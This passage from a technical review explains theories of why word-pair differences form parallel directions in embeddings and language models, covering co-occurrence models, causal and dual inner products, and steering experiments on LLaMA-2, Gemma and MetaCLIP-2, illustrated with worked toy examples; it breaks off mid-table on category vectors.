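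The theories differ in why the ratios should match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 2016 model by Arora and colleagues. In that model, a hidden topic vector drifts slowly through space as a text is written, and words near it are more likely to appear. If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, dot products equal PMI, and deviations from matching ratios largely cancel. Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make all the main directions of the PMI table equally strong, whereas their strengths vary widely in real text. An even spread also gives the space a shape unrelated to the ratios, although the strongest directions in real text correspond to meanings.

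Allen and Hospedales (2019) started from paraphrase, where a group of words means the same as a single word. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, which cites their work, describes a uniformity assumption in this line of research as somewhat unrealistic. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) avoids assumptions about the shape of the space. It proves that an analogy holds exactly when a shifted version of PMI between the two words of a pair is the same for all pairs and a similar condition holds across pairs. But the proof requires vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, and it does not explain why real words should meet these conditions.

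### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the matching ratios from a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. Each attribute independently multiplies how often two words occur together by a factor that depends on whether the words match on it. Suppose the factor for gender is 1.5 if the words match and 0.5 if they differ, and the factor for royalty is 1.8 if they match and 0.2 if they differ. "Queen" and "woman" match in gender but differ in royalty, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times as often as chance.

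| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

In every column, the ratio of the "queen" entry to the "king" entry equals the ratio of the "woman" entry to the "man" entry. This ratio is 3 for female neighbours and 1/3 for male ones, whatever their rank.

Korchinski and colleagues turn the table into word vectors by taking its eigenvectors, the independent patterns that add up to the table, and keeping the strongest. This table has four: a constant, royalty, gender, and a combination of royalty and gender that is positive for "queen" and "man" and negative for "king" and "woman". With the first three as coordinates, the two gender differences are identical. Adding the fourth lowers their cosine similarity to 0.11, because its value rises from "king"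 to "queen" but falls from "man" to "woman".

Taking logarithms turns the products of factors into sums, which removes the combination pattern. This would explain why analogies work better with PMI than with raw ratios. Adding dimensions helps at first with raw ratios but then brings in combinations of attributes, while accuracy with PMI should level off and stay high. Korchinski and colleagues found that PMI did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and that its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions.

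The model also explains why analogies between male and female words survive when all direct co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" near "queen", are deleted. A model with eight attributes has 256 words, and each co-occurs with all 256. Deleting the direct pairs for one attribute, such as gender, changes one entry per word in the co-occurrence table, and the other 255 still carry information about that attribute. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the direct pairs of each relation from the Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly fell.

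The theory doesn't require a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 per cent of the possible words, which removed over 97 per cent of the table, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well. The theory doesn't cover words with several senses, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses hierarchies by modelling co-occurrence as a function of the distance between two words in WordNet's tree of meanings.

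A table's eigenvectors describe the best possible vectors, which training may not reach. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solve for the vectors at every point in training under a simplified version of word2vec's objective, using only the statistics of the text and the training settings. They find that the model learns independent sets of directions one after another. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* extends the approach to models that predict the next word, where concepts also emerge as the principal components of statistics of the training data.

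Chang and McCallum give a similar reason for expecting parallelograms in GPT-2: contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. But this condition is harder to meet for whole texts than for single neighbouring words. The word "sacrificed" occurs in texts about chess, war and religion, and word2vec only has to match the average across them. A language model has to predict the chess text and the war text separately, so it has to fit exceptions that would cancel out in a co-occurrence table.

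### A derivation from next-token prediction

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues start from a language model's training objective. They assume a set of yes-or-no concepts and treat each token as one complete combination of their values. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The settled concepts alone determine the probabilities of the rest. Their model has one adjustable vector for each kind of context and one for each token, with no layers or attention heads.

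Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave gender open. If the log-odds of the female word against the male word are the same in all these contexts and for all pairs, the differences are parallel, apart from any component that doesn't affect the log-odds in these contexts. This follows from the argument about proportional log-odds. The condition holds if gender is statistically independent of all other concepts, which is a strong assumption about real text.

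The more original part concerns contexts that settle gender. In a text that can only continue with a female word, "king" should have a probability of zero. No finite logit achieves this, so training keeps pushing the logits of "queen" and "king" further apart. With Δ for the difference between the two words, f₁ for the context vector of "female" and f₀ for that of "male", the relevant part of the training loss is

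exp(−f₁ · Δ) + exp(f₀ · Δ).

Gradient descent reduces this loss by adding multiples of f₁ to Δ and subtracting multiples of f₀. Because the same two context vectors act on every pair, each difference grows without limit in the same direction, and its starting value matters less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the context vectors are held fixed, the cosine similarity between any two pairs' differences approaches 1.

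Suppose f₁ is (0, 1) and f₀ is (0, −1), and two pairs start with opposite differences, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Training changes only the second coordinate of each difference, which increases from 0. When it reaches 3, the differences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and when it reaches 10, 0.98. But each training step increases it by less as the loss shrinks. With small steps, the second coordinate after a training time of t is log(1 + 2t), so it takes about 10 units of time to reach 3 and about 11,000 to reach 10. Even in this ideal case, the differences are only roughly parallel when training stops.

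To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated artificial data with three to seven concepts, whose dependencies and probabilities they chose at random. The differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00. Many of these concepts depended on each other, so concepts don't have to be independent for their differences to be nearly parallel. The result also held with missing contexts, fewer dimensions and the Adam training algorithm.

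However, the differences may not become parallel if the model learns from too narrow a range of contexts. In an example with three concepts, a model trained only on contexts that determine the first or second concept learned two different directions for the second, depending on the value of the first. With words, this would mean that the step from "king" to "queen" is not parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". Training on a wider variety of contexts removed the dependence.

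If the context vectors are trained too, and all vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the theory predicts that differences between context vectors will line up with the word-pair differences. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction in LLaMA-2, using passages from translated books. The difference between French and Spanish context vectors was more similar to the word-pair directions for related language concepts than to those for other concepts. The similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of real language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

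The proofs cover an isolated part of the training problem and, as Lee and colleagues stress, apply only to the model's last layer. They also treat every concept alike, so they don't explain why LLaMA-2 has a direction for plurals but apparently none for thing⇒part.

### The role of frequency

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why some relations are linear and others aren't. The paper studies factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. After "Miles Davis plays the", for example, a model should predict "trumpet". The paper tests whether a single formula, o = W s + b, can replace the model's computation for all musicians. Here s is the hidden state at the musician's name in a middle layer, and o is the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the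 instrument. The matrix W and vector b are estimated from eight examples.

Their main measure, causality, is the share of cases in which editing s according to this formula changes the prediction to another chosen answer, such as "guitar". They compared causality with how often the two terms of each fact had appeared together in the training data. The training data of two OLMo models are public, so they could count these co-occurrences exactly at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

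Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's two terms appeared together, but only 0.66 with the frequency of the first term and 0.59 with that of the second. It was almost always above 0.9 once the terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, regardless of when in training this happened. That makes it less likely that frequent relations are easier for some other reason, although the study didn't change the training data to test this.

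A model can also state facts correctly without such a formula. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when given five examples, but causality was only 44 per cent. Each star had appeared with its constellation an average of 21 times in the training data.

These results don't carry over directly to word-pair differences. Adding a fixed vector is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. Other matrices can make changes that adding a fixed vector can't, such as rotating a circle of weekdays. A relation can therefore have a causality of 100 per cent without having a concept direction in the sense of Park and colleagues.

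### Which explanation fits which observation

The attribute model best explains why inflections did much better than synonyms or parts in BATS. Making a noun plural changes the verbs and number words around it in much the same way for any noun, so plurality behaves like one independent attribute. A bus differs from its seats in many attributes, and they aren't the same ones that separate a car from its engine. Frequency is unlikely to explain the poor result for parts, because all four of these words are common.

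Frequency is a better explanation where relations have a similar form but appear in the text at different rates, such as countries with their largest cities and stars with their constellations. Rare combinations give a model little evidence about the ratios that would have to match. Gradient descent is the only one of these explanations that also covers correlated concepts, as gender and occupation are in most text. But it has been shown to work fully only in simulations. In LLaMA-2, researchers have measured a shared component of the differences, which any of the theories could produce.

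Two findings are hard to reconcile. Korchinski and colleagues found that deleting every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, including those of capitals with their countries, had little effect on analogies, but Merullo and colleagues found that direct co-occurrence was the best predictor of linearity. Part of the reason may be that they measured different things. The vector for "Paris" can encode that it is a capital, and French, even if the word "France" never appears nearby in the text, whereas a model that has to complete a sentence about the capital of France must have learned that particular fact. Co-occurrence may also just reflect how much information the training data contain about a subject. Training a language model on text without the direct pairs, and then measuring both the word-pair differences and causality, would help to settle this, but neither group did so.

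## Comparing directions and adding them: the choice of inner product

Whether two word-pair differences are parallel depends only on the model's predictions, but the angle between the directions of two different concepts also depends on the model's coordinates. For example, two models can make exactly the same predictions even if the directions for gender and royalty are at right angles in one and 45 degrees apart in the other. A right angle between the two directions is therefore not enough to conclude that a model keeps the concepts apart.

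Steering has the same problem. Adding "queen" minus "king" to a context vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it may also make royal words more likely relative to ordinary ones. Two models with identical predictions can differ in whether this happens.

Both problems come from the inner product, which is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so determines lengths and angles. The usual choice is the dot product, also called the Euclidean inner product. Other inner products multiply one of the vectors by a matrix before taking the dot product.

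### Two models with the same predictions

Take any invertible matrix A, which is one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every unembedding vector by A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The two changes cancel in every logit:

(A⁻ᵀc) · (A u) = c · (A⁻¹A u) = c · u.

As Park and colleagues point out, the training objective has the same value for both versions, because it depends on the vectors only through the probabilities.

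For the toy model, let A be the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). It adds a vector's second coordinate to its first. Its inverse transpose subtracts a context vector's first coordinate from its second, so the context vector (1, 0.5) becomes (1, −0.5).

| Word | Original vector | Sheared vector | Logit in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.5 |
| queen | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 2.5 |
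| man | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | −0.5 |
| woman | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |

The royalty difference, "king" minus "man", is (2, 0) in both models. The gender difference changes from (0, 2) to (2, 2), but it is still the same for both pairs, so parallel differences stay parallel. Its length grows from 2 to 2.83, and its cosine similarity with the royalty difference rises from 0 to 0.71. With other matrices, the angle between the two differences could be anything strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

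### What equivalent models share

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties of a model hold for every other model with the same predictions. They build on an earlier theorem by Roeder and colleagues, which requires a model to be "diverse", meaning that its context vectors span the space and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. Every model with the same predictions and the same number of dimensions is then the first model transformed by some invertible matrix A, perhaps with a constant shift of all unembedding vectors.

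Some models may not be diverse, and two models can have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose a model's vectors have three coordinates. Its context vectors use only the first two, and its word-pair differences use only the first and third. Then only the first coordinate affects any log-odds. An equivalent model could drop the other two or distort them non-linearly. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect the log-odds.

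With the same restriction to the parts that matter, two word-pair differences are parallel in all equivalent models or in none. Marconato and colleagues note that even differences between random, meaningless strings such as "1fv0sywi" could be parallel if the model's predictions had the right symmetry.

They prove a similar result for questions about a text. Suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and a fixed linear formula gives the log-odds of "yes" against "no" from the context vector of the text without the question. If the formula relies only on the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, every equivalent model has such a formula, although with different coefficients. Having this kind of linear probe is therefore also an all-or-none property. The sheared model shows that having right angles between concepts is not an all-or-none property.

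These theorems require exactly equal predictions, which two separately trained models never have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are close but whose vectors are related non-linearly. The predictions are close in the sense that their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is small. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, taken over words drawn from the first model. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead measures closeness by a distance between logits, which does limit how far the representations can differ.

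Marconato and colleagues also allow any function from texts to context vectors, but real architectures are less flexible. In a Llama model, RMSNorm gives all context vectors the same length before the gain multiplies them. Most choices of A would break this pattern, so the transformed model would need an extra matrix after the normalisation. The architecture therefore restricts the choice of coordinates somewhat, but this is no reason to think that angles in the coordinates it allows reflect meaning.

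### Choosing the inner product by meaning

Park and colleagues propose using the meanings of words to choose an inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. English⇒French and male⇒female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is one that puts the directions of any two causally separable concepts at right angles.

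The reason for wanting such an inner product is that it turns word-pair directions into steering vectors. Consider the texts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The step from the first context vector to the second should make female words more likely and leave all separable concepts, such as language, alone. Let v_W be such a step for a concept W, let g_W be W's word-pair direction, and let g_Z be the direction of a separable concept Z. Then

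v_W · g_W > 0 and v_W · g_Z = 0.

After adding t times v_W to a context vector c, the log-odds of a word pair for Z are α (c · g_Z + t v_W · g_Z). The added term, t v_W · g_Z, is zero, so the log-odds stay at α (c · g_Z). For a pair that differs in W, the added term is positive and grows with t.

Any inner product can be written as g · M g′ for some matrix M. The main theorem states that if the inner product is causal, the steering vector is

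v_W = M g_W, up to positive scaling.

M g_W meets both conditions. Its dot product with g_W is the squared length of g_W under the new inner product, which is positive. Its dot product with g_Z is zero because the inner product is causal. If there are enough separable concepts, only one direction meets both conditions, so M g_W must be the steering vector.

In a space with d dimensions, the theorem requires d − 1 other concepts that are separable from W and whose directions, together with g_W, span the space. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, that means 4,095 concepts, but Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27.

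### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Fitting M to thousands of concepts is not feasible, so Park and colleagues instead assume that if a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its dot products with the steering vectors of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, learning that the token is French rather than English should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the list of tokens, not to ordinary text, where French could well occur more often with men.

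It leads to a simple formula. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The estimated causal inner product is

⟨g, g′⟩ = g · Σ⁻¹ g′.

This is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors, so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

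In the original toy model, Σ is the identity matrix, so the formula gives the ordinary dot product. In the sheared model, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender difference (2, 2) by this inverse gives (0, 2). The dot product of (0, 2) with the royalty difference (2, 0) is 0, so the two differences are again at right angles under this inner product.

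The same matrix corrects the steering vector. The table shows what happens to the sheared context vector (1, −0.5).

| Vector added | Log-odds of "queen" against "king" | Log-odds of "king" against "man" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2), the gender difference | 9 | 6 |
| (0, 2), the difference multiplied by Σ⁻¹ | 5 | 2 |

Adding the raw difference raises the ratio of the probability of "king" to that of "man" from about 7 to about 400, although the aim was only to change gender. Adding (0, 2) does not change this ratio.

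The correction works for every matrix A, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. This inner product therefore gives the same values in all equivalent models that are diverse, which makes it a much better basis for comparing models than raw angles. But other inner products have the same advantage. For example, we could weight tokens by how often they occur in text, or compare two word pairs by how strongly their log-odds correlate across a collection of texts. The only reason to prefer Σ⁻¹ to these is the assumption about randomly drawn tokens.

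The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the original toy vocabulary also contains "emperor" and "duke", both with the same vector as "king", while "empress" and "duchess" are missing because they are split into several tokens. The vectors for the original four words stay the same, but royal words are now mostly male, so the two coordinates are correlated. Under the formula, gender and royalty have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and the steering vector for gender becomes (0.6, 2.4). Adding it raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4.8, but it also raises the log-odds of "king" against "man" by 1.2.

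### The part that remains free

Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't single out one inner product. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and right angles between d concepts impose only d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues collect them in a diagonal matrix D. With the concept directions as the columns of a matrix G, each scaled to length 1 under the inner product, their result is

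M⁻¹ = G Gᵀ and Gᵀ Σ⁻¹ G = D.

They say that they have no principle for choosing D and use the identity matrix, which gives M = Σ⁻¹.

In the original toy model, the free numbers determine how long a step in royalty is compared with a step in gender. Giving M the diagonal entries 1 and 4 would make gender differences count as twice as long. Gender and royalty would still be at right angles, but the cosine similarity between the gender difference (0, 2) and "queen" minus "man", which is (2, 2), would rise from 0.71 to 0.89. So a similarity of 0 between separable concepts doesn't depend on D, but values between 0 and 1 do. Changing D also makes the steering vectors for the concepts in G longer or shorter without changing their directions.

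### From "king" to "queen"

Park and colleagues tested the steering vectors on LLaMA-2. They had ChatGPT-4 write texts that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary", and kept the 15 for which "king" was the model's most likely next word. They then added α Σ⁻¹g to the context vector, increasing α from 0 to 0.4.

The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. The lowercase⇒uppercase vector raised the log-odds of "King" and left those of "queen" almost unchanged, and the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither. For "Long live the", the five most likely tokens changed as follows (the underscore is a token).

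| α | Most likely tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen, _ |
| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King, _ |
| 0.2 | queen, Queen, _, lady, king |
| 0.3 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |

The switch from "king" to "queen" is weak evidence for the theory. If g is the difference between two words' unembedding vectors, adding Σ⁻¹g changes their log-odds by g · Σ⁻¹g, which is positive for any nonzero g. The same would happen with "cup" and "glass", or with two random tokens. When g is an average over several pairs, the log-odds of a single pair could fall, but their average over those pairs must still rise. Adding g without Σ⁻¹ would pass this test as well.

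The unchanged off-target log-odds are the informative result, but the 15 texts provide only one test of it. Because the vector is added after the last layer, it changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by the same amount for every text. That amount is α times the causal inner product between "King" minus "king" and the male⇒female direction. The steering test therefore measures again, for one word pair, whether two directions are at right angles.

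The same is true of another check, in which Park and colleagues plotted every token's dot products with two steering vectors. The values were uncorrelated for male⇒female and English⇒French, and correlated for two verb endings, "-s" and "-ing". But the covariance between the dot products with Σ⁻¹g_W and Σ⁻¹g_Z is

(Σ⁻¹g_W) · Σ (Σ⁻¹g_Z) = g_W · Σ⁻¹g_Z,

which is the causal inner product once more. So the evidence for the steering vectors is only as good as the evidence that right angles indicate separable concepts, and in a space with thousands of dimensions even unrelated random directions are nearly at right angles.

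Marinov and colleagues repeated the intervention with pairs of languages in the same three models. As they strengthened the intervention, the log-odds moved more or less steadily in the expected direction, though by different amounts for different languages. However, they gained little control over the text the models generated, which depended heavily on the context and on how words were split into tokens. Shifting the log-odds of listed word pairs is much easier than making a model write in another language.

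### Whether the choice matters in practice

The sheared model shows only that ordinary angles could be misleading. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts were also nearly at right angles under the ordinary dot product. They suggest that the starting values or some side effect of training may favour unembedding vectors that vary about equally in all directions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) justifies using ordinary cosine similarity with a similar argument, that gradient descent often produces a roughly Euclidean structure even though the training objective doesn't require one.

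The causal inner product still did better in LLaMA-2 in some cases. Under the ordinary dot product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words was highly similar to many concepts that should be separable from it. These similarities were much smaller under the causal inner product. English⇒French had a low similarity with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish under the ordinary dot product, although all three involve French, and a high one under the causal inner product.

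The difference was larger in Gemma-2B, a model from 2024, where the causal inner product still reflected the relations between concepts but the ordinary dot product didn't. Park and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma uses the same table for input and output, which may make the origin of the space meaningful. This can't be the whole explanation, since moving the origin doesn't change the difference between two word vectors.

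*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides evidence from a different method, the sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set, and researchers then try to interpret those directions. When the network was trained on an unembedding matrix without whitening, its directions had no coherent meaning, judging by the words that activated them most. This suggests that whitening can matter a great deal, although coherence here is a judgement based on examples.

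### Two descriptions of the same prediction

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the 2023 paper, abandons the fixed inner product for steering. It argues that two context vectors should count as close if they lead to similar probabilities, and that straight-line distance is a poor guide to this. In the original toy model, increasing the first coordinate of the context vector from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a royal word from 50 to 88 per cent, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 99.97 to 99.995 per cent.

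They measure closeness by the KL divergence. For two context vectors c and c′, with Z as the divisor in the softmax, it is

KL(c, c′) = log Z(c′) − log Z(c) − φ(c) · (c′ − c).

Here φ(c) is the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns in context c. For c = (1, 0.5) in the toy model, φ(c) is (1.76, 0.46). If the model assigned probability 1 to "queen" as the next word, φ(c) would be the unembedding vector of "queen".

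Every prediction can therefore be described by either the context vector c (the primal coordinates) or the average φ(c) (the dual coordinates). A straight line in one coordinate system is usually a curve in the other, so there are two natural paths between two predictions.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.89 to "Paris", 0.01 to "Berlin" and 0.10 to "the" after one text, and the probabilities of the two cities are swapped after another. The midpoint between the two context vectors gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35, because averaging context vectors averages the logits, which favours words that are plausible after both texts. The midpoint between the dual coordinates gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is the plain average of the two predictions. Park, Nief and colleagues compare averaging context vectors to the logical operator AND, and averaging dual coordinates to OR.

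This pattern appeared in a language model and in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. The primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did. The dual midpoint spread the probability over the pictures that suited either caption.

They describe dual interpolation as a mixture of the two predictions, but this is exact only if some context vector can produce the mixture. In the four-word toy model, no context vector can favour "king" and "woman" together. The vector (2, −2) favours "king" and (−2, 2) favours "woman". Both midpoints between them give all four words a probability of 0.25.

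### Dual steering

Dual steering, a new method from Park, Nief and colleagues, starts from a linear probe β, whose dot product with the context vector c gives the log-odds of a concept, up to a constant. The standard method, which they call Euclidean steering, adds β to c. They object that β belongs with the unembedding vectors and so is the wrong kind of vector to add to c. Dual steering instead adds β to the dual coordinates of c, written φ(c), and then looks for the context vector that has the new coordinates.

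Their example is the text "He is my", which might continue with "father" or "friend". Changing the gender should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". We can work through this with the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "father", (−1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend", and a probe that points from "father" to "mother".

| Stage | Context vector | father | mother | friend |
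|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Halfway, Euclidean steering | (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Halfway, dual steering | (0, −0.33) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| End, both methods | (−2, 1) | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Euclidean steering lowers the logit of "father" before the logit of "mother" is high enough to replace it, so "friend" temporarily becomes the most likely word. Dual steering avoids this by following a curve. The steering vector from 2023 wouldn't help, because multiplying the probe by Σ⁻¹ only changes its length in this example.

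Dual steering also has a theoretical justification, because among all context vectors c′ for which the probe has a chosen value k, it gives the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original. To find this vector, we minimise log Z(c′) − φ(c) · c′ subject to β · c′ = k. At the minimum, the gradient φ(c′) − φ(c) must be a multiple of β, so c′ lies on the path of dual steering.

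The theorem's second part concerns off-target changes. Treat "father or mother" as a single outcome, do the same for every other pair, and keep neutral words such as "friend" as they are. Park, Nief and colleagues call the probabilities of these outcomes the off-target distribution. Under one further assumption, the total divergence is

p · (divergence in gender) + (divergence in the off-target distribution),

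where p is the probability that the original prediction gave to all paired words. The probe's value determines the divergence in gender, and p doesn't change, so minimising the total minimises the off-target change.

The assumption is that, in a given text, the odds of the female word against the male word are the same for every pair. This is even stricter than requiring parallel differences, which allows each pair its own factor α. Park, Nief and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice, and add that dual steering can still behave differently from Euclidean steering when it doesn't.

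### The algorithm and its link to the 2023 formula

Finding the context vector for given dual coordinates is difficult, so the algorithm takes many small steps:

1. Compute the probabilities and keep the 20,000 most likely tokens.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ(c) of their unembedding vectors, weighted by these probabilities.
3. Solve (Σ(c) + 0.005 I) v = β for v, where I is the identity matrix.
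4. Move the context vector a small distance along v and start again.

Without the term 0.005 I, the step would be v = Σ(c)⁻¹β. The 2023 steering vector, Σ⁻¹g, has the same form, but Σ weights every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas Σ(c) weights each token by its probability in the current context. The right vector to add therefore changes from text to text, and even between steps on the same text. In the example with "friend", the direction is (−1, −0.96) at the first step and (−1, 0) at the halfway point.

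In the four-word toy model, the old and new methods steer gender in the same direction in every context. Every word there is either male or female, so there are no neutral words to protect.

Without the term 0.005 I, the equation may have no solution. This can happen when the model gives almost all probability to "father" and "uncle", because the covariance matrix then contains almost no variation between male and female words. With the term, the algorithm first moves towards less certain predictions, in which gender varies more. When the covariance is zero along the whole probe, the step is the Euclidean one.

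The extra term makes the algorithm as implemented depend again, to some extent, on the arbitrary choice of A, a drawback that Park, Nief and colleagues don't discuss. Exact dual steering would have the same effect on the predictions of all equivalent models because Σ(c) changes along with the coordinates, but the identity matrix in the extra term stays the same.

### Tests on Gemma 3 and MetaCLIP-2

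The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Park, Nief and colleagues compiled more than 300 token pairs for four concepts: three changes of verb form and English⇒French. They took the first 256 tokens of each of 10,000 web texts and selected positions where the three most likely next tokens all had the same value of a concept and a combined probability of at least 0.7.

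They computed two directions from these contexts rather than from a list of word pairs. The first was the difference between the two groups' average context vectors, and the second was the difference between their average dual coordinates. The second is closely related to a word-pair difference because, if the model were certain of the next word in each context, it would equal the average unembedding vector of one group's next words minus that of the other's. Both directions separated the two groups in held-out texts.

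Each test context was steered until the target concept had a probability of 0.9999 among the paired words. One text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", after which the model gave high probability to "maintain" and "operate". When this text was steered towards third-person verbs, Euclidean steering temporarily shifted much of the probability to "to", while dual steering shifted it directly to "maintains" and "operates". In MetaCLIP-2, steering started from "a photo of one cat" and moved towards dogs. Partway through Euclidean steering, the top result was a picture with both a cat and a dog, while dual steering changed the top result directly to pictures of dogs.

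Three measures tracked off-target changes: the total probability of the paired words, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of its outcomes. Dual steering generally did better on all three, for verb forms and translation in Gemma and for colours, shapes, animals and vegetables in MetaCLIP-2. Its advantage on KL divergence is unsurprising because it minimises almost the same quantity, so the ranking is a more independent test.

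Euclidean steering sometimes did about as well on the first two measures, usually when the vector added was the difference between average context vectors. This fits the older theory, in which such a difference is the right kind of vector to add to a context vector. Even in these cases, the ranking could change considerably.

The probes were also less accurate than the theorem assumes. At the same probe value, steered context vectors usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural ones did. The experiments measured only next-token probabilities in one language model, so they don't show whether dual steering improves longer texts.

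### What remains of the 2023 account

The theorem about log-odds still holds. If a steering vector is at right angles to the direction of capitalization, adding it leaves the log-odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. Park, Nief and colleagues object that this isn't enough, because the probabilities can change considerably while the log-odds stay the same. In the example with "friend", comparing pairs that differ only in capitalization, however many, would not reveal that the probability of "friend" had doubled.

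The 2023 results may include an example of this. For the text "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", LLaMA-2's second most likely next word was the neutral "monarch", after "king". At the strongest setting of the male⇒female vector, the top five were "woman", "queen", "female", "her" and "member", and "monarch" was no longer among them. An ideal change of gender would not have changed the probability of "monarch".

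The newer paper replaces the fixed steering vector for each concept with a path that depends on the text, but it doesn't offer a similar replacement for comparing concepts. We could use Σ(c)⁻¹ as an inner product, but the angle between gender and royalty would then vary with the context. Researchers who want a single similarity score for two concept directions still have to decide how to weight the vocabulary, and the equal weighting used in 2023 remains an assumption.

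## Whether right angles between directions show separate concepts

Park and colleagues checked whether their estimated causal inner product puts separable concepts at right angles in LLaMA-2. They scaled each of their 27 concept directions to length 1, computed the inner product for all 351 pairs, and displayed the absolute values as a heatmap with one row and one column per concept.

Most cells were close to zero. The exceptions formed blocks among related concepts, such as the ten that involve verbs and the four pairs of languages. Lowercase⇒uppercase also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters. The ordinary dot product produced a broadly similar pattern in LLaMA-2, but not in Gemma-2B.

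The definition requires the directions of separable concepts to be at right angles but does not restrict other pairs, so two concepts whose heatmap cell is close to zero may still not be separable. An inner product that put almost all directions at right angles would also satisfy the definition. The heatmap therefore supports the theory only if right angles are rarer among concepts that are not separable.

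### How a category gets a vector

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite to subtract. The paper represents a category by the set of words that belong to it. One category is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

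Adding the vector for "animal" to a context vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds or "dog" over "cat". This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector. By the same argument, all other words must share one lower value. Since the unembedding vectors have no fixed origin, we can shift them so that this lower value is 0. We then choose the vector's length so that its dot product with each animal word equals the square of that length. The length matters because the sum or difference of two directions depends on their lengths.

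Suppose that, after whitening, every mammal word has the vector (2, 2), every bird word has (2, −2), and all other words have (0, 0). The category vectors are then as follows.

| Category | Vector | Dot product with mammal words | With bird words | With other words |
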